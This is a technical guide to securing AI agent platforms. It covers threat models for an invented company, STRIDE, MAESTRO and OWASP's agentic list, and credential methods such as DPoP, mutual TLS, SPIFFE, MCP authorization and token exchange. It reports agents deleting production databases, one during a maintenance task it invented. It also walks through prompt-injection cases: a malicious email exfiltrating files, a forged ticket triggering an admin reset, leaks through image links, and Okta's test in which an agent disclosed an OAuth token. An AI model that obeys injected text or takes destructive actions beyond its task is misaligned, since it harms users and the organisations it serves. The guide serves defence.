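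Suppose a malicious email hijacks the assistant of one employee, Omar. The hijacked session can use his three tokens and run a script that prints the container's settings, including the administrator key. With that key, it can read and decrypt the token store. The tokens in it give access to the mail, files and customer records of all 400 employees.

Removing the shared key changes this a great deal. The company revokes it at the cloud provider, since deleting it from the containers would leave any copies working. In place of the shared key, each session gets a credential that can write to only one storage folder.

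| What the attacker starts with | Exposed while the shared key exists | Exposed after its removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hijacked session | 3 tokens directly; through the key, the cloud account and all 1,200 tokens | 3 tokens and one storage folder |
| The shared key | The cloud account and all 1,200 tokens | Nothing |
| The token store | All 1,200 tokens | All 1,200 tokens |

A hijacked session now exposes one four-hundredth of the tokens it did before. Copying the token store still exposes as many as before, because whoever copies it has the tokens and doesn't need the key. Reducing that exposure takes other measures, such as splitting the store or making stolen tokens useless elsewhere.

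Two numbers in the table depend on facts the team would have to check. A hijacked session stays at three tokens only if the component that issues tokens will not issue anyone else's to Omar's session. If a session can get a token by naming any employee, that component is a confused deputy and the number returns to 1,200. The tokens also open mailboxes, so whoever copies the token store may still get into the cloud account if someone once emailed an administrator credential to a colleague.

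The number of tokens is also only a rough measure of harm. Omar's file token alone gives access to everything that colleagues have shared with the whole company, which may be most of what an attacker wants. The graph should therefore include the folders and tables that each token gives access to.

If the Token Security figure for dormant agents, 65.4%, applied to these 400 assistants, about 262 would never have run but would still hold some 786 tokens. Revoking those tokens would cut the token store's exposure from 1,200 tokens to 414 without interrupting anyone's current work.

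### Marking trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that don't fully trust each other. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes traditional threat modelling as splitting a system into components, finding the trust boundaries and listing the possible threats at each.

The invented platform has boundaries where mail from strangers enters the model's context, where the platform turns the model's output into a tool call, where a script contacts the cloud, and where a session requests a token.

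A boundary between two agents in the same company is easy to overlook. Apelblat gives the example of a support system with three agents. An intake agent reads incoming tickets, a second agent looks up account data, and a third can reset anyone's credentials. The sender of one ticket claims to be locked out of administrator account 91024 and asks for an urgent reset. The intake agent copies the account number from the message and passes the task on. The third agent resets the credentials because the request came from inside the company.

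No component checked whether the sender had any right to that account. The number began as text from a stranger and became an internal instruction on the way, without any agent malfunctioning or anyone stealing a token. Apelblat adds that a security team watching ordinary logs would see a trusted service doing something it has permission to do.

The graph therefore needs lines for the flow of text as well as for authority. Text lines run from each source that outsiders can write to, such as a mailbox or a web form, to every agent that reads it, and on to whatever that agent writes for other agents. If a text line reaches an agent with more authority than the original writer had, that agent is a possible confused deputy.

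### Permissions that are dangerous only together

Administrators usually approve an agent's connections one at a time, and each may look reasonable because reading company files, reading mail and opening web pages are all useful. OWASP warns that agents can chain tools in ways that get around restrictions that each tool enforces correctly. For example, an agent might fetch sensitive data through one service and include it in an answer that the wrong person can see.

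*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies the most dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can place an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may then fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. If Omar's assistant reads a malicious email but cannot send anything out, it may give Omar a wrong answer, but it cannot leak his files. If it can send messages but reads only text that Omar wrote, the attacker cannot instruct it. If it reads strangers' mail and can reply but cannot access anything private, it has nothing secret to send.

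In practice the three are hard to separate. A mail connection provides all of them, because anyone can write to the mailbox, its contents are private and the assistant can reply. Willison describes the same problem in a GitHub tool for MCP, which could read public issues written by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

The outward channel is the easiest to miss. An agent that can load images can leak stolen text by putting it in an image's web address, and it can do the same with a link that the user clicks. Willison notes that vendors fixed almost all of the reported cases quickly, usually by closing such a channel. When users combine tools from several vendors, no vendor can do this for them.

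He is sceptical of filters claimed to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through. He advises people who combine their own tools to avoid the trifecta altogether. This is sound advice for preventing data theft, but it is very restrictive because it rules out even an ordinary mail assistant.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

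- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a file, so [C] is wider than Willison's outward channel. If a task needs all three properties, the agent's actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

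Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant. To remove [A], the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. To remove [B], it runs in a test environment that holds no sensitive data. To remove [C], it sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has read the draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

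Willison soon objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that a diagram of the rule wrongly marked the combination of untrustworthy input and changing state as safe. An agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change state may do damage without seeing private data. He conceded that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Pairing sensitive access with the ability to change state has a similar weakness. The agent that deleted a production volume at Railway needed only a powerful token and a wrong decision, and the rule would have let it run unsupervised. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve, calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, and notes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

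Counting properties one session at a time can also miss an attack that spans sessions. Suppose one assistant in the invented company reads strangers' mail and saves a summary to a shared folder. The next day, another assistant reads that summary while it works with customer records and sends reports to outside partners. If the team treats the shared folder as trusted, both sessions appear to pass, even though a malicious instruction in an email can travel through the summary to an agent that has private data and a way to send it out. The lines for text in the graph are meant to show this path.

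### Applying STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP list

A graph shows what an attacker could reach but is little help in imagining what could go wrong on the way. Lists of threat types help with that, and they work best as prompts for people already looking at the graph.

STRIDE is a classic list from Microsoft, whose name is made of six initials. On the invented platform it might produce the following entries:

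- Spoofing (posing as someone else): an intruder uses a copied token as if he were the employee.
- Tampering: someone alters the instructions that an assistant keeps between sessions.
- Repudiation (denying an action): the cloud log contains only the shared key, so nobody can prove who deleted a database.
- Information disclosure: an intruder copies the token store.
- Denial of service: a runaway assistant uses up the request limit of the customer database.
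- Elevation of privilege (gaining more permissions): a script reads the administrator key.

This list includes the company's worst problem, even though STRIDE has no category for AI. That qualifies Huang's argument in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) that STRIDE lacks the scope for data poisoning, unpredictable decisions and interactions among agents. Poisoned training data is a real threat, but a company that rents its model can do little about it, while it can remove an administrator key today.

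STRIDE is less useful for the malicious email. The sender may be using his real name, nobody altered the message in transit, and the assistant has permission to read files and send mail. An analyst can classify the attack as elevation of privilege, since a stranger can now use Omar's permissions, but only an analyst who already knows about prompt injection will think of it. An assistant that accidentally deletes the wrong records fits even less well, because STRIDE is designed for threats from an attacker.

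Huang's alternative is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), which the Cloud Security Alliance published. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and applications. A team using it goes through the typical threats to each layer, then looks for threats that cross layers. IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* gives supply-chain attacks and lateral movement (using access to one system to get into others) as examples of cross-layer threats.

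The layers prompt people to check areas that a STRIDE session might miss. Under observability, Huang lists leaks of sensitive information through logs, which is how LiteLLM believes its engineers' GitHub tokens were exposed. Under the ecosystem, he lists manipulation of an agent's goals, misuse of its tools and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do.

The drawback is length. The ecosystem layer alone has thirteen threats, including false marketplace reviews and manipulated agent pricing, and neither of those is very relevant to an internal platform.

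A team that fills in the layers one by one can also miss the most important route. In the invented company, the malicious email enters through the ecosystem layer, the key is in the infrastructure layer, and the token store belongs to data operations. The team may record three moderate problems without noticing that together they form a severe one. The cross-layer step is meant to prevent this, and it is much easier to do with the graph.

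OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO but didn't adopt it for its own guide, partly because a formal method can deter newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers traditional threats.

OWASP's own Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report that hundreds of people contributed and that experts from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere reviewed it. The ten entries are:

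- ASI01, agent goal hijack
- ASI02, tool misuse
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04, supply-chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05, unexpected code execution
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents
- ASI08, cascading failures
- ASI09, exploitation of people's trust in agents
- ASI10, rogue agents

ASI03 matters most for this subject. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, describes it as the case "when an agent inherits more authority than it should have". According to the slides, the causes are weak scoping and changing delegation, and the abuse works through "cached credentials, inherited roles, or unintended delegated scopes".

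In the example on the slides, a developer's assistant holds a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings. When the assistant hands a task to a coordinating agent with fewer privileges, it accidentally passes the token along too. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

Other accounts of ASI03 add useful variants. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an administrator's login key after installing a security update, so an ordinary user can later prompt it to reuse the key. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* includes attackers who register a fake agent under a name like "Admin Helper" to inherit trust. Snyk stresses the "attribution gap" that arises when an agent has no identity of its own. Such an agent can hardly have permissions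 that fit it, and others can abuse the credentials it inherits.

An analyst who applies ASI03 to the invented company finds the administrator key almost immediately, because every script inherits it from its container. ASI03 also covers the token component that might give Omar's session someone else's token. The malicious email falls under ASI01 and the misuse of Omar's own mail tool under ASI02, so OWASP's list is the only one of the three that puts this attack at the top.

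OWASP's list is weaker on faults that have little to do with agents. An intruder can copy the token store through an ordinary database flaw without involving an agent, and none of the ten entries closely describes this attack. The theft at Salesloft Drift was roughly of this kind. OWASP's guide leaves general threats to its other lists, such as those on web applications and APIs, so a team that uses only the agentic list will have a gap in its threat model around its largest store of credentials.

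| Threat to the invented company | STRIDE | MAESTRO | OWASP Top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An email makes an assistant send files out | Elevation of privilege, if the analyst thinks of it | Goal manipulation; tool misuse | ASI01, ASI02 |
| A script reads the shared key | Elevation of privilege | Lateral movement | ASI03 |
| An intruder copies the token store | Information disclosure | Data exfiltration | No close entry |
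| The cloud log shows only the shared key | Repudiation | Repudiation | ASI03 |
| An assistant deletes records by mistake | No category | No close entry | ASI10, loosely |
| Unused assistants keep working tokens | No category | No close entry | ASI03, loosely |

None of the three handles the last two rows well. OWASP's ASI10 does cover accidents, since its example is an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database during a maintenance task it had invented, but the heading suggests something more sinister. Dormant agents result from poor housekeeping, and a team can find them only by checking its inventory.

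For a platform with many users, it makes sense to start with the graph, apply STRIDE at each boundary, and then check the result against OWASP's ten entries. MAESTRO takes longer, but it is worth the time if a company trains its own models or lets its agents interact with outside agents.

### Ranking the threats and giving each an owner

The usual way to rank threats is to multiply likelihood by impact. For agent platforms, the likelihood would be close to a guess because incident counts are lacking. But the team does know how much each threat exposes, what an attacker needs beforehand, and whether the company can undo the damage, which is enough to rank the threats roughly.

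OWASP's numbering can't replace a threat model. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* argues that identity should rank higher than third, because goal hijack and tool misuse can do no more damage than the agent's access allows. Auth0 acknowledges that identity controls can't prevent supply-chain faults, code execution bugs or cascading failures at their source, but similarly argues that they limit how far the damage spreads.

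Both companies sell security products for agents, but the argument holds in the invented example, where the same malicious email exposes either 1,200 tokens or three, depending on one key.

The company's list might look like this. The controls are only named here, since each needs a design of its own.

| Rank | Threat | Exposed | Control | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A script in any session reads the shared key | Cloud account and 1,200 tokens | Revoke the key; issue a narrow storage credential per session | Head of cloud operations |
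| 2 | An intruder copies the token store | 1,200 tokens | Split the store; bind tokens to the platform | Lead platform engineer |
| 3 | An email makes an assistant send files out | One employee's three services | Limit recipients; ask before sending to new ones | Product manager for the assistants |
| 4 | An assistant deletes customer records by mistake | Records that one employee may edit | Delay deletions; keep tested backups | Owner of the customer database |
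| 5 | Unused assistants keep working tokens | Adds to rank 2 | Revoke tokens after a period without use | Identity administrator |

The top ranking is easy to justify, because an attacker needs only an email and gains everything. Ranks 2 and 3 could reasonably be swapped. Copying the store exposes 400 times as many tokens, but an attacker has to break into it first, whereas anyone can send an email. A company whose employees handle merger documents might well rank the email higher.

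A team could address rank 5 first because doing so takes little effort and reduces the damage from rank 2.

Each owner should be a named person who can make the change, because "the security team" usually cannot alter how the customer database handles deletions. After each change, the team reruns the calculation on the graph. The result is better evidence than a signature on the document for answering OWASP's question of whether the team did enough.

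### Signs of a poor threat model

Some threat models cover only the language model. They list offensive answers, invented facts and users who trick the model into breaking its rules, and their diagram shows the model as a box with one arrow in and one arrow out. Such a threat model may be correct, but it wouldn't have helped the invented company. A quick test of a threat model is whether it lists the credentials a hijacked agent could use.

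If the inventory includes no agents that have gone unused for months, the team probably hasn't checked the token store or the mail provider's list of connected applications. People tend to list the agents they work with and forget others, such as an assistant that someone set up for a trial last spring.

Tool names also mislead. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes a finance executive whose agent needed only to check the day's meetings. The agent was correctly limited to a "calendar" tool, but the tool signed in with the executive's full Google token. Anyone who took over the tool's connection could also have read all of the executive's mail and documents. Similarly, a "search" tool can carry data out if it sends its queries to an outside address.

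A good threat model records, for each tool, what its credential permits and which addresses it can contact. The surest way to find out is to try the credential in a test account.

The remaining sign is age, which the date on the front page shows. The Cloud Security Alliance's post on applying MAESTRO criticizes threat models that go out of date as soon as they are written. A single new connection on an agent platform can complete the lethal trifecta, so a team does better to generate the graph from the platform's settings and repeat the calculation whenever someone adds a tool or widens a scope.

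## Authenticating agents to APIs

Under the invented company's threat model, each session needed a narrow credential, and tokens had to be bound to the platform. Both requirements depend on how an agent proves to an API that it is authorized to make a request. The methods differ mainly in what an attacker must copy to make the same request from somewhere else.

### Credentials that work for whoever holds them

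An API key is a long random string. A developer creates it on the service's administration page and pastes it into the agent's settings, and the agent sends it with every request. The service looks up the account the key belongs to. This keeps out callers who have no key, but anyone who copies the key can use it until someone revokes it.

If several agents share one key, the service can't tell them apart. Revoking the key also stops all of them, so administrators tend to put off replacing it. Some services let the owner limit a key to certain functions or network addresses, which makes a stolen copy less useful.

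A long-lived bearer token is slightly better. The user approves it through OAuth or creates it on a settings page, and the service records her name and the token's scopes. A thief who copies a token with only the "read mail" scope can't send mail, but he can read the user's mail from anywhere for months.

With short-lived OAuth tokens, the authorization server issues an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token to the API with each request, and that token typically expires within minutes or hours. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which exchanges it for a new access token. Access tokens are more likely than refresh tokens to end up in logs and error reports, but a thief who finds one in last week's log can't use it because it has expired.

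A refresh token is a more valuable target than an access token, because whoever can use it can keep obtaining new access tokens. A server-side application usually has to present its client secret along with the refresh token. If the platform stores the two together, an intruder who copies the whole store has both, so short access token lifetimes offer little protection.

### Tokens bound to a key: one DPoP request

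A stronger method ties the token to a key pair. The private key makes signatures and the public key lets anyone check them. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardised a way to do this in ordinary web requests. Suppose Maria's assistant needs to list her messages:

1. The platform creates a key pair. It keeps the private key in a hardware or software module that signs on request but never releases the key.
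2. The platform asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a short signed message, called a proof. The server issues a token tied to the public key, usually by including the key's hash, a short fingerprint computed from it.
3. For each request to the mail API, the platform signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The mail API checks the token and the proof before it answers.

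| Content of the proof | In Maria's request | What the API checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HTTP method | GET, which reads data | It matches the method of this request |
| Address | The mail API's message list | It matches the address called |
| Creation time | One second ago | It is recent, within seconds or minutes |
| Unique identifier | A random string | The API has not seen it before (not every API checks this) |
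| Hash of the token | The fingerprint of Maria's token | It matches the token sent |
| Public key | The platform's | It verifies the signature and matches the key tied to the token |

If a thief copies Maria's token from a log and sends it without a proof, the API refuses the request. It also refuses if he signs a proof with his own key, because that key doesn't match the one tied to the token. If he has also copied one of the platform's proofs, he can use it only with the same method and address, and only for a short time.

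A server can close even that gap by keeping a list of used identifiers, but Fett and colleagues concede that this is not always feasible when several servers answer at one address without shared records. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so a thief with a fresh proof for sending mail could try to use it to send a different message. Connection encryption normally stops a thief from capturing a proof in transit.

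DPoP gives much less protection against an attacker inside the platform's own process. The attacker's code can't export the private key, but while the platform is online, it can ask the module for signatures that the API will accept. It can also get proofs signed with future timestamps, for use later on another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work and uses them elsewhere, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. An API can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the API supplied (a nonce), but a nonce doesn't stop requests made through the running platform.

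Prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to run code in the process. If the model follows the instruction hidden in Maria's invoice, the platform signs a correct proof for the call that forwards the message, as it would for any other call the model requests.

DPoP also fails without an error when the API doesn't support it. According to Fett and colleagues, such an API would presumably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. An operator can check by sending the token from another machine without a proof, which an API that enforces DPoP should refuse.

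### Mutual TLS

TLS encrypts web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key. Under the RFC 8705 standard, the authorization server ties the token to the client's certificate, and the API checks that it matches the certificate on the connection.

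A copied token is then useless without the private key. The client sends no separate proof that an attacker could steal, and the connection protects the whole request, including its body. As with DPoP, an attacker inside the process can still send requests over the connection.

Mutual TLS can be difficult to deploy. Fett and colleagues note that client certificates give a poor experience in browsers, which is one reason DPoP exists. Many companies also end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, which must then pass the certificate details safely to the API. Mutual TLS suits a hosted platform that calls a few APIs whose operators support it.

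### Workload identity: no stored secret to begin with

A platform that uses DPoP or mutual TLS still needs a first credential to identify itself to the authorization server. Storing that credential in a settings file reintroduces the risk that someone copies it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of standards for giving a running program an identity without a stored secret.

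In a typical installation, each machine runs a small identity service that has proved to a central server which machine it is on. When an agent's process starts, it requests an identity from the local service without presenting a password or key. The service gets details about the process from the operating system, such as its account and container image, and compares them with a list that administrators maintain. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate in the name of the process and replaces it before it expires. The process can use the certificate for mutual TLS or to obtain an OAuth token from an authorization server that accepts it.

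This stops attackers from stealing lasting secrets from source code, settings files and old backups, because none are stored there. In the invented company, a hijacked script could not have printed an administrator key if the container had never held one. But the script runs inside the container, so if the identity service recognises only the container as a whole, the script can request the same identity as the legitimate program. The company would therefore have to run scripts in separate containers, under an identity that can write to one storage folder.

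SPIFFE can also issue the identity as a signed token instead of a certificate. The token is simpler to send through intermediaries, but it is a bearer token, so a thief can use it until it expires.

The NIST post names SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 as ways for enterprises to identify and authorize agents. The two do different jobs. A SPIFFE certificate may show that a request came from the company's assistant program, but if the program serves 400 employees, the certificate doesn't show which of them the program was working for. Showing that requires a token that names both the user and the agent. Many outside services don't accept SPIFFE identities and still expect a token or a key.

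### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, sets out the rules for MCP servers. That revision was current as of September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026).

Authorization is optional under the specification. Servers reached over the web "should" follow the authorization rules, which is weaker than "must". Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the agent should not follow them, and should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Other programs running under the same account can often read those settings.

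A web server that follows the rules uses OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth 2.0 and later security advice. The agent's software first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the request and returns the location of the authorization server. The software then opens the user's browser there, specifying which MCP server the token is for and sending the hash of a secret. After the user approves, the software receives a one-time code, which it exchanges for the token. It must also reveal the secret to show that it started the exchange, so someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it.

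The most important part of a token is its audience, the server it names. An MCP server must reject any token not issued specifically for it. So if Maria connects a calendar server that turns out to be malicious, its operator can't use the token he receives to access her mail server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. When the mail tool server calls the mail provider, it must use a separate token from the provider's authorization server. Otherwise, a downstream service could receive a token that another party had obtained for another purpose, and would have difficulty telling which client was calling. However, the tool server then holds tokens for all its users' mailboxes, which makes it another target for attackers.

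The July revision also tightened the requirements for clients. Agents deal with many authorization servers, and a malicious one may try to obtain an authorization code that an honest one issued. The client must now check the issuer's name when a response includes it. According to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client also must not reuse its own credentials at a different authorization server.

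These measures don't stop someone who copies Maria's token for the mail server from using it there, because the core specification still has clients send bearer tokens. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, and for clients that cannot keep a secret, they must replace the refresh token each time it is used. Fett and colleagues consider binding a token to its sender more robust than limiting its audience, which they say many deployments have found prohibitively cumbersome. DPoP, which binds tokens to their senders, also prevents the calendar operator's attack because each proof names the address it is for. MCP's choice to limit the audience is easier for existing services to adopt, but it does little against theft from the client's own storage.

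Tokens can also accumulate permissions. If a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, the client normally requests a new token with the old scopes plus the missing one. An agent that runs for weeks may end up with every scope its tasks have ever needed.

### How MCP servers authenticate in practice

Two measurements from 2026 suggest that most servers don't use OAuth. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) probed 7,973 live servers:

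| Method | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a worse result from a smaller group, with 380 of 414 audited internet-facing servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Some servers that used static tokens accepted predictable or even empty values. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, the study counted 687 tools that offered operating system command execution to anyone who could reach the server, without requiring a credential.

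The difference between the two shares of servers without OAuth, 69.55% and 91.8%, probably comes largely from which servers each study examined. An outsider can audit an open server more easily than one that requires a login, so the smaller sample may contain too many open ones. Both figures also count servers, not users or data. A server that only searches public documentation has little need for a login, but the 687 command tools are harder to excuse. The larger study found that static keys are common where there is a single user. OAuth matters most where a server connects to people's accounts, and neither percentage isolates that group.

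### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

A well-chosen credential can still leak if the agent can read it. Okta, which sells identity management products, tested this in 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* reports that the testers gave the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, full access to a computer, including the user's iCloud Keychain, where Apple devices store passwords. The testers played an attacker who had taken over the user's Telegram account. The agent could refuse risky actions, but it eventually disclosed an OAuth token in the Telegram chat.

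The test covered one scenario with one model, and IT Brew gives no success rate. Okta's Jeremy Kirk said such attacks take long, slow work. The attacker could also have done harm by telling the agent to use the credentials directly. Disclosing them adds a risk, because a copied token may keep working after the user recovers her Telegram account.

One failure is enough to show that a model's refusals can't be the only protection for a secret. Okta advised limiting agents' access, avoiding long-lived tokens and storing secrets centrally. The company has an interest in selling such controls, but its advice is close to NIST's.

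A credential broker is a service that holds API credentials and makes API calls on the agent's behalf. The model is given only a label such as "Maria's mailbox", which the broker replaces with the real token outside the agent's reach. A hijacked agent then has no token to disclose, but it could still trick the broker into misusing the token (the confused deputy problem), so the broker has to check each request.

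Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a strict version in which the broker, which they call a custodian, executes only an operation that the user has approved. Suppose the assistant wants to email the invoice totals to Maria's accountant:

1. The assistant makes the call with a label in place of the token.
2. The software in front of the custodian turns the call into an exact description, *o*. It includes the credential, the action, the recipient, a hash of the message, an expiry time and the permitted number of uses. The custodian adds a random value, *r*, which works once.
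3. Maria's phone shows her the description. If she approves, her passkey (a sign-in key protected by the device) signs a value computed from *o* and *r*. The same approval produces a key that unlocks the stored token.
4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the token, sends the message and returns only the result to the assistant.

The signed value is

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and the label is fixed text that marks what the signature is for. If a hijacked assistant changes the recipient after Maria approves, H(o) changes, β changes with it, and the signature no longer matches. If it submits the same approval again, the custodian has already used up *r*.

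The stored tokens stay encrypted under keys that require a user's passkey, so copying the custodian's database doesn't reveal them. This would help the invented company, which stores 1,200 tokens.

### What trust moves to the broker

The custodian has the unlocked secrets in memory while it makes a call, so an attacker who controls the running custodian can take them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend hardware that shields a program's memory. Protection against this attack is the only one of the seven security properties they define that their protocol can't provide by itself.

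Maria also has to trust the description on her phone. If the software that writes it leaves out the blind-copy line, a hijacked assistant could add a recipient she never sees, and her signature would still be valid. If she approves a harmful message that the phone displays correctly, the custodian will send it.

Few people would approve every call an agent makes, so SUDP allows standing grants, which permit repeated use, such as reading an inbox, until they expire. Standing grants weaken the protection because a hijacked assistant can read any message the grant covers, and the custodian must keep the key that unlocks the stored secrets for as long as the grant lasts.

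A call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer token. The test used a simulated passkey on one machine and left out the time a person needs to read and approve a request, which would be far longer. Yu and colleagues leave open how much overhead approvals would add under realistic workloads, and they have not yet checked their security proofs with automated tools.

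The SUDP paper also compares SUDP with other systems. Existing secret managers and proxies keep secrets away from the agent to varying degrees but don't tie each use to a user's approval of that operation. Delegation protocols for agents do more to record who authorized what, but leave a reusable credential with the agent. The distinction is useful, though SUDP's own designers chose the criteria on which it scores best.

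Most platforms could start with a simpler design, such as a broker that lets each agent use a fixed list of functions and destinations and asks a person only about other requests. This already keeps tokens out of the model's context and is much easier to add to existing services.

### Choosing by deployment

NIST's August post says that organisations can already use dynamic, tightly scoped, audience-restricted tokens, and refers them to the draft of NIST IR 8587 for best practices in managing tokens. How much of this an operator can achieve depends on where the agent runs and what the service accepts.

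| Deployment | Credential to prefer | Where to keep the secret | Theft or misuse that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent on an employee's computer | Short-lived OAuth token for one service, bound with DPoP where the API supports it | Private key in the computer's protected key storage; agent in a sandbox without access to saved passwords | A hijacked agent, or malware that can use the key, acts while the computer is online |
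| Agent on a hosted platform | Workload identity for the process, exchanged for a short-lived token per session; mutual TLS or DPoP where the API supports it | User tokens in a broker that runs separately from the agents and their scripts | A hijacked session misuses its own tokens; an intruder takes over the broker |
| Third-party service that accepts only API keys | A separate key for each agent, with the narrowest permissions and addresses the service allows | The broker only, never the agent's settings or the model's context | Anyone who copies the key from the broker can use everything it permits |

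When a third-party service doesn't support checking proofs or expiry dates, an operator can still have the broker require a short-lived, narrow token from the agent before using the key, and can block every function the agent doesn't need. The key itself keeps all the permissions the service gave it, so the operator should also replace it on a schedule and ask the service to offer a safer kind of credential.

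## Binding each action to a user and an agent

When a platform signs each request with its private key, an API can verify that the request came from the platform, but not which of the platform's agents made it or for which user. Whether the API can identify the agent and the user depends on whether the agent acts by impersonation or by delegation.

### Impersonation and delegation in the log

An agent impersonates Maria when it uses her credentials, so that the service sees only her. Under delegation, the agent acts for her under its own identity, and the service records both. Suppose her assistant emails the invoice totals to the accountant. If it uses her password or login session, the mail service writes a line like this:

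```
09:14:22 user=maria action=mail.send to=accountant result=ok
```

Under delegation, the line would be:

```
09:14:22 user=maria actor=office-assistant grant=g-581 action=mail.send to=accountant result=ok
```

The first line is what would be recorded if Maria sent the message herself. The second line shows that the assistant sent it, and the grant number can be used to find the record of what she allowed.

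The difference also matters before anything goes wrong. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop, Kalyanasundaram points out that an impersonating agent can't be given less access than the person who started it. The mail service can't block the assistant from deleting messages while allowing Maria to, because both act as the same principal.

Many organisations can't tell which agent took an action because their agents share an API key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as principals of their own.

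An ordinary OAuth access token usually records the client application as well as the user, so it may show the mail service that Maria was using the platform. But a platform can run hundreds of agents under one client registration, and the token doesn't show which one acted.

### How token exchange produces a delegated token

RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, defines a way to swap one token for another. Suppose for now that Maria's company runs the mail service, the assistant and the authorization server:

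1. Maria signs in, and the platform receives a token for her.
2. The assistant obtains a token for itself, for example through its workload identity.
3. The platform sends both to the authorization server. Maria's is the subject token and the assistant's is the actor token. The platform asks for a new token that lets the assistant read and send mail.
4. The server checks both tokens, applies its policy on whether this assistant may act for Maria, and issues the new token.

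The server signs the new token, whose main contents (called claims) might be:

```
{
  "iss": "company-auth-server",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" },
  "aud": "mail-api",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "exp": 1793697600
}
```

The issuer, "iss", is the server that signed the token. The subject, "sub", is Maria, whose authority the assistant uses, and "act" identifies the assistant as the actor. The audience, "aud", is the mail API. The expiry time, "exp", is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 09:20 UTC on 3 November 2026.

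The same exchange can produce a token without the "act" claim, which amounts to impersonation. Support for token exchange therefore doesn't guarantee that the logs will show the agent, so a buyer should ask the vendor to show them a token and check it for the claim.

Two valid tokens also don't prove that the user approved the agent. An attacker who controls another agent could submit that agent's token along with a stolen token for Maria. Maria's token can include an optional RFC 8693 claim, "may_act", that lists who is allowed to act for her. Without it, the authorization server has to keep its own record of which agents she has approved.

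### A two-step chain

The assistant now passes the search to a sub-agent called the invoice reader, which needs only read access. The platform makes a second exchange, with the assistant's token as the subject token and the invoice reader's token as the actor token.

| | Maria's own access | Assistant's token | Reader's token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Actor | None | Assistant | Reader, with the assistant listed as the previous actor |
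| Audience | Mail API | Mail API | Mail API |
| Scope | Read, send, delete, change settings | Read, send | Read |
| Expiry | When she leaves the company | 09:20 | 09:17 |

The chain keeps Maria's limits if each step grants no more than the one before it. Writing Sₙ for the scope after step n and tₙ for the expiry time:

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀ and t₂ ≤ t₁ ≤ t₀

Both Kalyanasundaram and Otsuka et al. require this, but RFC 8693 leaves it to the authorization server's policy. A badly configured server could give the reader permission to send because Maria has it. The platform can also skip the exchange and give the reader the assistant's token, which is roughly how the coordinating agent in OWASP's GitHub example got a powerful credential.

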